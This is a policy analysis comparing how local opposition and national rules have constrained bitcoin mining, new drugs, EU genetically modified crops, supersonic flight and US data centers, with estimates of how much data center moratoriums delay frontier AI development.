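Hidden mining has continued in China despite the ban. Chinese authorities searched for mines by looking for unusual electricity use and for internet addresses connected to mining pools, according to Forkast, a trade publication. Even so, China had about 14% of worldwide mining in October 2025, the third-largest share of any country, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025). Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. These sales figures are useful evidence because they don't depend on where miners claim to be. Industry sources told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that much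 of the hidden mining was in Xinjiang, which has more electricity than it can send to the rest of the country. Some local governments had also built more data centers than they could fill, according to Reuters' source at another machine maker. Officials in such places may have had little reason to enforce the ban.

The ban may also have undermined its environmental aim. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study that found bitcoin's environmental footprint worsened after miners left China.

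### Limits on a mobile industry

One refusal is usually enough for local opponents to win, but the miner can still build in any other place that is willing. If ten counties each have an 80% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about 11%. The chance is higher if counties copy one another, as they seem to have done in Washington. Kazakhstan also became less welcoming after power cuts in late 2021. Its government raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones, and mining there fell.

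Even a complete ban by one American state would have had a small direct effect. At the end of 2021, New York had 9.8% of the country's mining, or about 3.7% of the world's. Washington had less than half as much. China's ban affected far more machines than any local limit because it covered the whole country at once. But the Chinese government had no power over mines abroad and couldn't find all the mines in China.

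Local officials often got what they wanted even when miners moved elsewhere. Chelan County's commissioners wanted to protect their customers from the cost of mining, so it didn't matter to them if the same machines ran in Texas. Their decision did very little to reduce mining worldwide, and China's ban reduced it for only about six months.

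## Technologies held back by national safety rules

Nuclear plants, transmission lines and crypto mines all need large, conspicuous sites, which neighbors can oppose. Anyone who studied only such industries would overestimate how much local opposition constrains new technologies. New drugs, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners depend much less on any one site, and national rules (or EU-wide rules, for crops in Europe) held them back more than local opposition did.

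These three are famous for strict rules, so they can show how strongly a national rule can constrain a technology, but not how often this happens.

### New drugs

From 1938, American law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked, ended automatic approval, and gave the FDA more control over tests on people.

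The efficacy requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which does work as a sedative. An FDA reviewer had already kept the drug off the American market under the older safety rule. Proof of efficacy isn't strictly a safety matter, though a useless drug can harm a patient who takes it instead of one that works.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA, calls economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency. Peltzman counted the drugs introduced each year that contained a single chemical nobody had sold before.

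| Period | New drugs per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 |
| 1955–58 | 42 |
| 1959–62 | 44 |
| 1963–66 | 17 |
| 1967–70 | 15 |

The average number of new drugs introduced each year fell by about 60% after the 1962 amendments, from 42 to 16. Introductions might have fallen anyway, so Peltzman estimated what would have happened under the old law. He used data up to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the prescription market, then applied that relationship to later years. It predicted more than twice as many new drugs as companies introduced, and he attributed the gap to the amendments.

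Losing these drugs would have mattered little if most of them were useless, so Peltzman used sales figures to test whether the amendments had kept useless drugs off the market. If they had, drugs introduced after 1962 should have held their sales better than earlier ones, because doctors would have had less reason to stop prescribing them. He found no such improvement. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the amendments had not reduced the share of ineffective drugs and had doubled the cost of developing a new drug. He estimated the net cost to Americans at $300–400 million a year, mostly from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

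The main criticism of Peltzman's study is that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, and others feel better because they expect to, so a drug that does nothing can sell well for years. The FDA's review of drugs from before 1962 supports this criticism, since by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 30%, ineffective. Some of the drugs that the amendments kept out were probably ineffective too, so Peltzman's estimate of the net cost is less reliable than his count.

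The decline may also have had other causes. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and chemists may have already made the easier discoveries. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, which didn't require proof of efficacy for most of the 1960s. Drug research became less productive in both countries, but the decline was smaller in Britain. The amendments therefore probably caused a large part of the American decline, but not all of it. If they caused only half, they still prevented about 13 new drugs a year, or roughly 100 by 1970.

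Grabowski and Vernon also found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation was a major reason for the rising cost and risk of drug research. Innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could presumably afford long trials more easily than small companies could.

By the mid-1970s, American firms were increasingly introducing new drugs in other countries first. They couldn't export unapproved drugs from the United States, so they built factories overseas. But they still needed the FDA's approval to sell those drugs at home, so moving didn't free them from the rule. Crypto miners could escape local rules by leaving Plattsburgh because they could sell the same bitcoins from anywhere.

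### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union applies through the authorities of one member state. It can ask for permission to import the crop, have farmers grow it, or both. The application describes the inserted DNA, compares the plant with a conventional one and usually includes animal feeding studies. The European Food Safety Authority then assesses the risks to people, animals and the environment.

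The final decision is political. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. To approve or reject the draft, they need a qualified majority, which today means at least 55% of countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority for or against the draft, even on appeal, the Commission can decide by itself. An authorization lasts up to ten years.

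Approvals stopped in October 1998 under an earlier version of this procedure, although no law ordered the halt. In June 1999 several governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules for labelling and tracing modified crops, and they had enough votes to do so. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of an insect-resistant sweet corn after ministers had failed to agree. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

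The EU has since approved dozens of modified crops for import, largely as animal feed, but in recent years its farmers have commercially grown only one, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, just before the halt. An application to grow another maize has been pending since 2001, even though the food safety authority gave a favorable opinion in 2005.

In 2015 the EU let each member state ban the growing of an authorized genetically modified crop on its own territory. A government can't justify a ban by disputing the EU's safety findings, but it can cite land-use planning, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out that year. These reasons resemble those county boards give for refusing a data center, but one national decision covers every farm in the country. Hundreds of local councils had also declared themselves free of modified crops, mostly without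 legal force.

The opt-out applies only to cultivation, so it doesn't stop a country's farmers from buying imported modified feed. The Commission had hoped that reluctant governments would stop blocking approvals once they could ban cultivation on their own territory, but no new approvals for cultivation have followed.

The EU is loosening its rules for gene-edited plants. Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants needed the same authorization as older genetically modified crops. Member states' governments adopted a more permissive regulation in April 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), and the European Parliament approved it in June.

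The law firm Osborne Clarke says the new system judges a plant by its final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made it. Plants in the first category count as equivalent to conventional varieties once national authorities verify their status. The European Commission says plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorization and labelling.

The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026 (Brunton 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but most of it won't apply until July 2028 because the European Commission must first write the detailed rules. By then, even simple gene-edited plants will have faced the full procedure for the ten years since the court's ruling.

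### Supersonic flight and Concorde

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its route, so it affects people far from any airport. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by having military aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Public anger at such tests led the FAA to prohibit civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, except with special permission.

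The FAA's ban on all supersonic flight over land concerned noise more than crash safety. The agency imposed it because researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. According to its proposal *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA did not object to high speed in itself. Oklahoma City residents could not veto the test flights, but their complaints contributed to the national ban, much as a dispute over one reactor at Calvert Cliffs changed nuclear licensing everywhere.

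The British-French airliner Concorde could still fly at supersonic speed over the Atlantic. Its makers always considered flights between New York and Europe the key to commercial success, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Indefinite Ban Against Concorde Landings at New York Airport Overturned as Unreasonable* (1977). In February 1976 the Secretary of Transportation approved a 16-month trial at Kennedy airport in New York and Dulles airport near Washington. Flights to Dulles began that May because the federal government owned the airport. But the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy, had banned Concorde in March for up to six months, and in July 1977 it extended the ban indefinitely.

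British Airways and Air France sued the Port Authority. In June 1977 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *British Airways Bd. v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* that federal approval of Concorde's trial flights didn't override an airport owner's power to set reasonable noise rules. The Port Authority never set one that applied to Concorde. It argued that its existing limit, which it had applied to other jets for nearly 20 years, didn't account for the plane's low-frequency vibrations. Its consultant could measure the vibrations but not how much they would annoy people, and the authority didn't pay for the research to find out.

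The same court ended the ban that September. In *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, Chief Judge Kaufman (1977) wrote that Concorde could meet the existing limit and was "in imminent danger of being studied into obsolescence". Another judge agreed that the ban had to end but thought the authority had acted in good faith. He pointed out that Dulles had received 1,387 complaints about Concorde in a year of very limited flights. About 1,000 people lived in the area around Dulles where forecasters expected noise complaints, compared with almost 500,000 around Kennedy.

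The Supreme Court refused to extend the ban in October, as Time reported in *The SST bites the Big Apple*, and regular flights to Kennedy began on November 22. The local ban had delayed Concorde's most important route by about 18 months compared with Dulles. The court left the Port Authority free to adopt a new noise limit if it was reasonable and applied equally to all aircraft.

The national rule has lasted more than 50 years and covers every overland route in the country. Flying supersonically from New York to Los Angeles could have saved hours, but under the rule Concorde would have been no faster than an ordinary jet. The rule probably wasn't the main reason so few Concordes entered service, though. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its final rule, though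 it had proposed one in 1970. Concorde also used a lot of fuel per passenger, and oil prices rose sharply later in 1973. The rule may have done more to discourage a successor, since its designers would have had to plan without overland routes.

In July 2026, the FAA proposed repealing the prohibition. The proposal would allow aircraft to fly faster than sound over land if the boom's pressure at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twentieth of Concorde's. One way to meet this limit is to fly at a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025.

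Comments on the proposal closed in August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. In March, the House had passed a bill requiring similar changes, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. BNN Bloomberg reports that the FAA aims to finish its new standards by mid-2027. The standards must also cover noise at takeoff and landing, and the FAA doesn't expect anyone to apply to certify a new supersonic aircraft under the first rule alone.

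### When national rules constrain most

Drugs, modified crops and supersonic airliners share three features, though not to the same degree.

| Technology | Needs permission first | One regulator for the whole market | Depends on a contested site |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Modified crops in the EU | Yes | For imports, but less so for growing since 2015 | Rarely |
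| Supersonic airliners | Yes, for each aircraft design and for supersonic flight over land | Yes, except for airport noise | Only at airports |

When a technology needs permission first, delay alone can hold it back. European governments kept genetically modified crops out for more than five years by not approving them, without having to prove that they were dangerous. The Port Authority tried something similar at Kennedy, but a court could compare its ban with its treatment of other jets, and decided that the Authority had waited too long.

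Relocation is less useful when a single regulator controls access to customers across the whole market, as the EU does for modified crops, than when it controls only production, as China did for bitcoin.

National safety rules and local opposition can both constrain the same technology. Nuclear reactors needed contested sites, and licensing also constrained them heavily. When a technology needs no contested site, local opponents have less to block, but national rules are no stronger as a result.

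AI models have some of these features. Companies usually train the most capable models in large data centers, which neighbors can oppose. But a town that refuses a data center doesn't stop its residents from using the model, because a finished model can serve a whole country from buildings elsewhere. A national regulator, however, could require approval before a company offered the model to anyone in the country, wherever it was trained. Legislators would have to create that power, since existing AI statutes mostly require companies to disclose information rather than get approval before release.

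Approval might still constrain AI less than it constrains drugs, because models are easier to copy. Making an unapproved drug takes a factory or at least a laboratory. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and if a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. A regulator could stop large companies from selling access to it but would struggle to find every copy, much as China struggled to find hidden mines.

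A rule that covers only sales would also not apply to models that a developer uses only internally. Drug law partly avoids this problem because companies need permission to test a new drug on people, years before they sell it. An equivalent AI rule would have to cover training or internal use.

A regulator also needs something to measure. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, and the FAA can now measure the pressure of a boom at ground level. Researchers have no equally accepted test of whether an AI model will cause severe harm. In 1973, when the FAA had no standard for sonic booms, it prohibited nearly all civil supersonic flight over land. The Port Authority lost in court after it failed to set a standard for vibration. An AI approval law would therefore have to specify whether a company may release its model when nobody can tell whether it is safe.

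## Data centers: how much local opposition has stopped

By March 2026, groups in 49 US states were opposing data centers, and by October local governments had adopted more than 300 moratoriums. Research firms reported that opposition had blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects every quarter. Construction still kept growing. These figures seem to conflict mostly because they count different things.

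### The spread of local bans

The most widely quoted figures on local opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Moratoriums also increased, from 55 in force in April 2026 to 183 by about August, according to the newsletter Interconnected. The October figure of more than 300 comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts about chips and data centers. Miklian's count of 445 counties is higher, probably because it includes other kinds of restriction.

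As Miklian's data suggested, many governments now act before any developer proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, where nobody had proposed a data center. Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal either, but adopted a moratorium through 2031 because officials worried about the water supply. Such moratoriums may discourage developers from applying, but they don't stop any existing project.

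State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Maine came closest to adopting one, but its governor vetoed the bill in April. Developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of data centers there.

By late September, 17 ballot measures on data centers had advanced in the 2026 election cycle, and another 10 had failed to advance. The measures covered zoning, voter approval of new projects, energy and water use, noise, and financial guarantees tied to tax breaks. A noise limit usually makes a data center more expensive without preventing it, but a voter approval requirement could let voters block each project.

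*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) describes the November midterms as "ruled by data center ballot measures". It's less clear whether the issue decided contests between candidates. Planetizen, the planning news site that published the article, notes that party control flipped in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but that local data centers had a mixed effect in rural counties.

### New York and Texas

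In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not apply to existing data centers, smaller new ones, or data centers in other states that serve New Yorkers.

The statewide pause may not have stopped much, because some of the largest proposals in the state had already stalled. Lysander had its own moratorium, and the Tonawanda project was on hold. The pause could matter more in Massena, where the proposed data center is far above the threshold and the town board voted against a local moratorium.

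Texas matters much more to the industry. SemiAnalysis expects the state to supply close to 30% of the data center capacity added nationwide in 2028. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused grid connections for data centers and ordered an audit of the projects waiting for one. By April, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts.

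Most of those requests probably came from developers who will never build, so an audit that removed them could help the other developers in the queue. But on September 21 the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality also froze its permits for data centers. The freeze affected developers who had planned to avoid the queue by generating their own power, because they need the commission's permission to run the generators.

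The length of the Texas freeze is uncertain. According to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report published two days before the midterms, Abbott could reopen permitting once ERCOT finishes its audit and a state board finishes reviewing water use. ERCOT aimed to file its report on December 10. If permits resumed around then, the freeze would have lasted less than three months.

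Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until legislators protected household bills, gave communities a say and ended the industry's tax breaks. The legislature's regular session runs until the end of May 2027. Approvals frozen until then would have been on hold for about eight months, or close to a year if officials also waited for the new laws to take effect. A long freeze looks more likely now that party control in Texas has flipped.

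The Texas freeze applies statewide rather than to one project, so it isn't a typical local infrastructure fight. But the state imposed it over concerns about power and water, and it doesn't limit what AI models may do.

### What the dollar totals count

Data Center Watch monitors activist groups, elected officials and social media for opposition to particular projects. It then adds up the publicly disclosed values of the projects that stopped or slowed amid that opposition.

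| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. If a county rejects a $1 billion data center and opponents delay a $10 billion one by six months, the value "blocked or delayed" is $11 billion, although the industry has lost only the $1 billion project and six months' use of the other.

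When Data Center Watch has reported blocked and delayed projects separately, delays have made up most of the total. Its first report, which covered about two years, found $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found $24.2 billion blocked and $73.7 billion delayed in that quarter. The blocked share was 28% in the first report and 25% in the second. For the first quarter of 2026, the report's summary gives only the combined figure of $130 billion. If the blocked share was similar, opponents blocked between $32 billion and $37 billion of that, though the share may have changed.

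News reports sometimes fail to distinguish blocked projects from delayed ones. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) correctly describes the $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026 as "blocked or delayed", but Uko's headline, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026), describes all of it as blocked.

A few very large projects can also make up most of a dollar total. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the number of affected projects more than doubled, but their total value fell by about 30%. Project Jupiter, the delayed development in New Mexico, has an announced value of $165 billion, more than the $156 billion that Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports for all projects blocked or delayed in 2025.

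Announced values are also a poor guide to what a developer would have spent. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, Data City, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026. SemiAnalysis found no sign of construction in satellite images and little on the company's website beyond a contact button. If neighbors had objected and the company had dropped the project, a tracker might have recorded billions of dollars in blocked investment.

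Data Center Watch's figures could be too low in other ways. Its total value leaves out projects whose developers never disclosed one, and its counts leave out projects that developers decided not to propose. 10a Labs also sells the full reports and advises clients on political risk, so it benefits if that risk looks serious. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but it's a reason to want to see the list of projects behind them.

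The $64 billion figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from a different firm, Relae (formerly Carbon Direct), which helps companies with climate projects. Relae counted 16 projects that stopped because of community opposition, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally denied seven and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew five.

Relae's $64 billion probably represents a larger loss than Data Center Watch's $68 billion for the previous quarter, because Relae's figure excludes projects that were only delayed. If blocked projects made up a quarter of the $68 billion, they were worth $17 billion. But the two firms may define a stopped project differently, so it isn't safe to conclude that cancellations nearly quadrupled in three months.

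Relae's earlier work also shows how much the count depends on definitions. Carbon Direct (2026) found 46 projects worth $170 billion that were blocked, withdrawn or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Data Center Watch found at least 75 in a single quarter within that period. A separate Carbon Direct summary gives six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 by mid-May 2026. These add up to at least 51, more than the 46 projects on its own list, so the yearly numbers may come from another source.

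Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million. That can't be right if projects worth $64 billion stopped in a single quarter, and the intended figure was almost certainly $271 billion.

Electrical capacity is a better measure of lost output than dollars. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that local opposition cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025, according to the research service Heatmap Pro. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. At the end of that year, the research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts of US data center projects, a third of it under active development, according to CIO Dive. The cancelled capacity equals about 2% of that total, or 6% of the active portion. The 6% figure is too high if some of the cancelled projects were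 never active.

### Why most moratoriums delay nothing

SemiAnalysis tried to measure the effect of moratoriums directly. Its analyst Maya Barkin assessed whether each data center planned in a place with local restrictions would be late. The firm's first published estimate, in September 2026, was that 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts faced a delay. By mid-October its estimate was 2.3 of about 21 gigawatts, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Three projects accounted for all of the delayed capacity.

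The 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity in SemiAnalysis's estimate equals 6% of the 38 gigawatts of data centers it expected to come online in 2027. The 6% only compares sizes, since some of the delayed capacity may have been due in another year. It also isn't a permanent loss, because the estimate covers delays, not cancellations.

Most moratoriums don't affect planned data centers because they cover the wrong place, the wrong permit or the wrong period. Some cover places where nobody was planning a large data center. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers, and no plans for any beyond an early stage. Google's proposal for a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, prompted Superior, Wisconsin, to adopt a one-year moratorium, but Superior's council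 has no authority over Hermantown.

Other moratoriums pause a type of approval that the developer has already received. If a county stops accepting rezoning applications, a company whose land it rezoned last year can still continue with its building permit. Councils also often exempt projects that are under way, as Birmingham's did.

Finally, a moratorium may end before it delays a project. Suppose a council adopts a six-month pause in June, while a developer is still doing engineering work and won't need approval until February. The pause will end in December without delaying the developer, unless the council extends it or adopts stricter rules.

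The audit is good evidence that the number of moratoriums is a poor measure of how much they constrain the industry. It's weaker evidence about local opposition as a whole. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, only four ended because of zoning bans. The other 12 were denied or withdrawn, which can happen in a county that has never adopted a moratorium.

SemiAnalysis also left the Texas permit freeze out of its 2.3-gigawatt figure. That was reasonable in an audit of local moratoriums, but the firm now considers the freeze the biggest single risk to its forecast.

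Outsiders can't easily check the audit because the firm sells the underlying data. Its customers include technology companies and investors, who presumably want accurate forecasts. But the firm has spent much of 2026 publicly arguing that fears of a slowdown are exaggerated.

### Opposition, power and equipment

Data centers often open late for reasons other than local opposition. A dispute over one forecast shows how easily people confuse the causes of delay.

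*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), published by the research firm Sightline Climate in February 2026, predicted that 30–50% of the capacity announced for 2026 would not come online that year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline blamed limited power and equipment as well as community opposition. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. But Sightline's database contained only nine cancelled projects, so the firm was mainly predicting delays.

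In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Within days, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, other outlets were reporting that half of the year's data centers had been cancelled. At the end of July, Patrizio (2026) still used the more cautious version, "up to 50%" delayed, in the headline *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

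Knuhtsen and colleagues think even the cautious version is wrong. By their account, Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts of capacity in the United States in 2026 and found only about 5 under construction. They say the two largest technology companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They argue that most of the supposedly late capacity belonged to speculative projects, without financing or equipment, that nobody should have expected in 2026. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its 2026 forecast by about 1% for data centers that the largest companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that developers build to lease.

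Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. If developers announce 12 gigawatts for a given year and 7 arrive, a firm that tracks announcements will report that 42% is late, while a firm that expected only 7 will report no delay. Both can be right, and neither result shows that local opposition caused the shortfall. SemiAnalysis's criticism of the construction figure is more serious because it concerns how many buildings exist.

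Some projects in SemiAnalysis's data were late because of construction problems. A developer building a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late deliveries added about two months, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than expected. SemiAnalysis estimates that the first phase took 10 or 11 months.

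Project Jupiter is harder to classify. Its developers planned to power the site with two sets of gas turbines, each of which would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter federal review. State regulators calculated that one set could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026, they postponed their decisions by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plans to change their applications.

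In April, Oracle, the technology company behind the project, replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which should emit much less. But fuel cells also need gas. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and FERC's staff objected that a required historic preservation review was missing. FERC then began a full review. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, although Oracle said in June that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027.

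Local opponents slowed Project Jupiter at several stages, and the refusal to let the pipeline cross state land was a siting decision. But even without opposition, the developers would have needed a pipeline that hadn't been built and an air permit that their first design might not have qualified for. SemiAnalysis concludes that opponents rarely stop a large, well-financed project but can delay it by enough months to miss important deadlines.

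Across the industry, power supply is probably a bigger cause of delay than local opposition. Gordon Dolven, a research director at the real estate firm CBRE, said that "Power and electrical equipment is still the main driver of construction delays", according to Construction Owners. A site that needs a new transmission line can take much longer to build. Wood Mackenzie also blamed queues for grid connections when newly planned capacity fell by half in the last quarter of 2025.

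Opposition can still contribute to power shortages, since a developer who reports one may be waiting for a transmission line that opponents in another county have delayed.

Opposition may also delay data centers that eventually get built and so wouldn't be described as blocked. According to Heatmap, a bank found in 2026 that more than 60% of the capacity due in 2027 was not yet under construction. Shortages of equipment and labor explain part of this, but Heatmap suggests that resistance to siting could have the same effect. Developers usually pursue several sites at once and expect to lose some. If a company needs two sites and each has a 50% chance of approval, it has to pursue four on average. If the chance falls to 25%, it has to pursue eight. It may still build two data centers, but later and at higher cost.

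### Announcements and construction

Many misleading comparisons set a figure for announced projects against one for buildings under construction.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $130 billion, first quarter of 2026 | Announced value of projects blocked or delayed |
| $64 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Planned investment in projects that stopped |
| 4.7 gigawatts, 2025 | Planned power use of cancelled projects |
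| 241 gigawatts, end of 2025 | US projects at all stages, a third of them active |
| 7.5 gigawatts, first half of 2026 | North American construction activity |
| More than 24 gigawatts | Capacity in advanced construction at 40 sites, due in 2027 |
| 38 gigawatts | Forecast of capacity coming online in 2027 |
| 2.3 gigawatts | Forecast of capacity that local moratoriums will delay |

Construction figures show no decline. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reports that construction activity rose by 24.8% in the first half of 2026, to 7.5 gigawatts, after power problems had briefly slowed it. SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 sites in an advanced stage of construction, totaling more than 24 gigawatts. The two reports must define the market very differently, so their totals can't sensibly be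 added or subtracted, but both found that construction had increased.

Construction has risen, but companies might have built even more without local opposition. CBRE found that customers had already leased more than 80% of the space under construction, so demand exceeded what developers could finish.

### Data centers due in 2028

Opponents who win today mostly affect data centers that would have opened in 2028 or later. A large project can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, and most of those due in 2027 are too far along to stop. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of capacity due that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction.

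This weakens one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss most cancellations because the projects were at an early stage, with no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. That is a good reason to think the cancellations won't reduce capacity in 2026. But every data center goes through an early stage, which is when local officials have the most power to refuse it. A project that lost its rezoning vote in 2026 might have been operating in 2029. Whether the industry loses that capacity depends on how many other early projects can replace it, and SemiAnalysis thinks there are far more than the industry needs.

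The firm's forecast is less certain for 2028. It expects the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and developers had not started building most of it by November 2026. Barkin and colleagues looked at 13 states that account for 70% of this capacity. Ten of those states were electing a governor, and nine of the 20 major-party candidates wanted to pause new construction. The other 11 wanted developers to meet conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades. The two parties were about evenly divided.

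If candidates who favored a pause had won wherever one was running, about 30 gigawatts of the capacity planned for 2028, or 48% of the national total, would have been in states whose winner favored a pause. If the less restrictive candidate had won everywhere, the figure would have been 5.7 gigawatts, or 9%. These figures are for capacity exposed to a pause, and actual delays would be smaller because many projects would already have their permits or could wait. A pause can also expand, as in Oregon, which in October extended an earlier freeze on the use of state land to cover air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

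Texas alone could change the conclusion of SemiAnalysis's audit, because it accounts for close to 30% of the 62.2 gigawatts, or about 18 gigawatts. If a long freeze pushed a quarter of that into 2029, it would delay about 4.5 gigawatts, twice the amount affected by all the local moratoriums in the audit combined.

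## Whether fewer data centers slow frontier AI

Local moratoriums have delayed only a small share of planned data centers, though statewide freezes could delay far more. For people who want advanced AI to be slower or safer, these delays matter only if they hold back frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. A refused permit slows frontier AI only if nobody builds an equivalent data center elsewhere and the AI company can't shift computing power from other uses. Even then, better algorithms could make up for the loss.

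### From lost capacity to lost time

AI data center capacity grows exponentially, so anyone can convert a loss of capacity into a loss of time. If capacity doubles every T months and a share f of it is missing, then:

delay = T × log2(1/(1 − f))

The logarithm is the number of doublings the industry needs to make up the loss. If half the capacity is missing, the industry needs one doubling, which takes T months.

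The capacity that SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay equals 6% of the capacity it expects to open in 2027. If capacity doubles every 12 months, a 6% loss means a delay of about one month. If developers rebuild half the lost capacity elsewhere, the loss is 3% and the delay is about half a month.

Both results are too high, because the 6% is a share of one year's additions. The formula should use a share of all the capacity that would otherwise exist, including data centers from earlier years. When capacity doubles in a year, the additions make up half of the year-end total, so losing 6% of them removes 3% of the total. The delay is then about 16 days, or 8 if developers rebuild half. It would also be temporary, since SemiAnalysis expects these data centers to open eventually.

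Measuring capacity in gigawatts causes a smaller error in the other direction. New data centers usually hold newer chips, which do more calculations with the same power, so losing 3% of the power could mean losing more than 3% of the compute.

The 12-month doubling time is an assumption. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, finds that the capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Total capacity may grow more slowly. The industry makes up a given loss sooner when growth is faster.

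| Share of total capacity missing | Delay if capacity doubles every 12 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 days | 9 days |
| 6% | 1.1 months | 19 days |
| 25% | 5 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7 months |

### Where blocked data centers go

Nobody has tracked enough rejected projects to know what share developers build elsewhere, but some do move. According to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a developer that met opposition in Memphis moved its project just across the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. Masley thinks large AI companies mostly don't bother to fight local opponents, because other counties are competing for the same projects.

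Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (August 2026) argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because a data center in Texas works as well as one in New York. But it notes that Texas had just announced its own pause.

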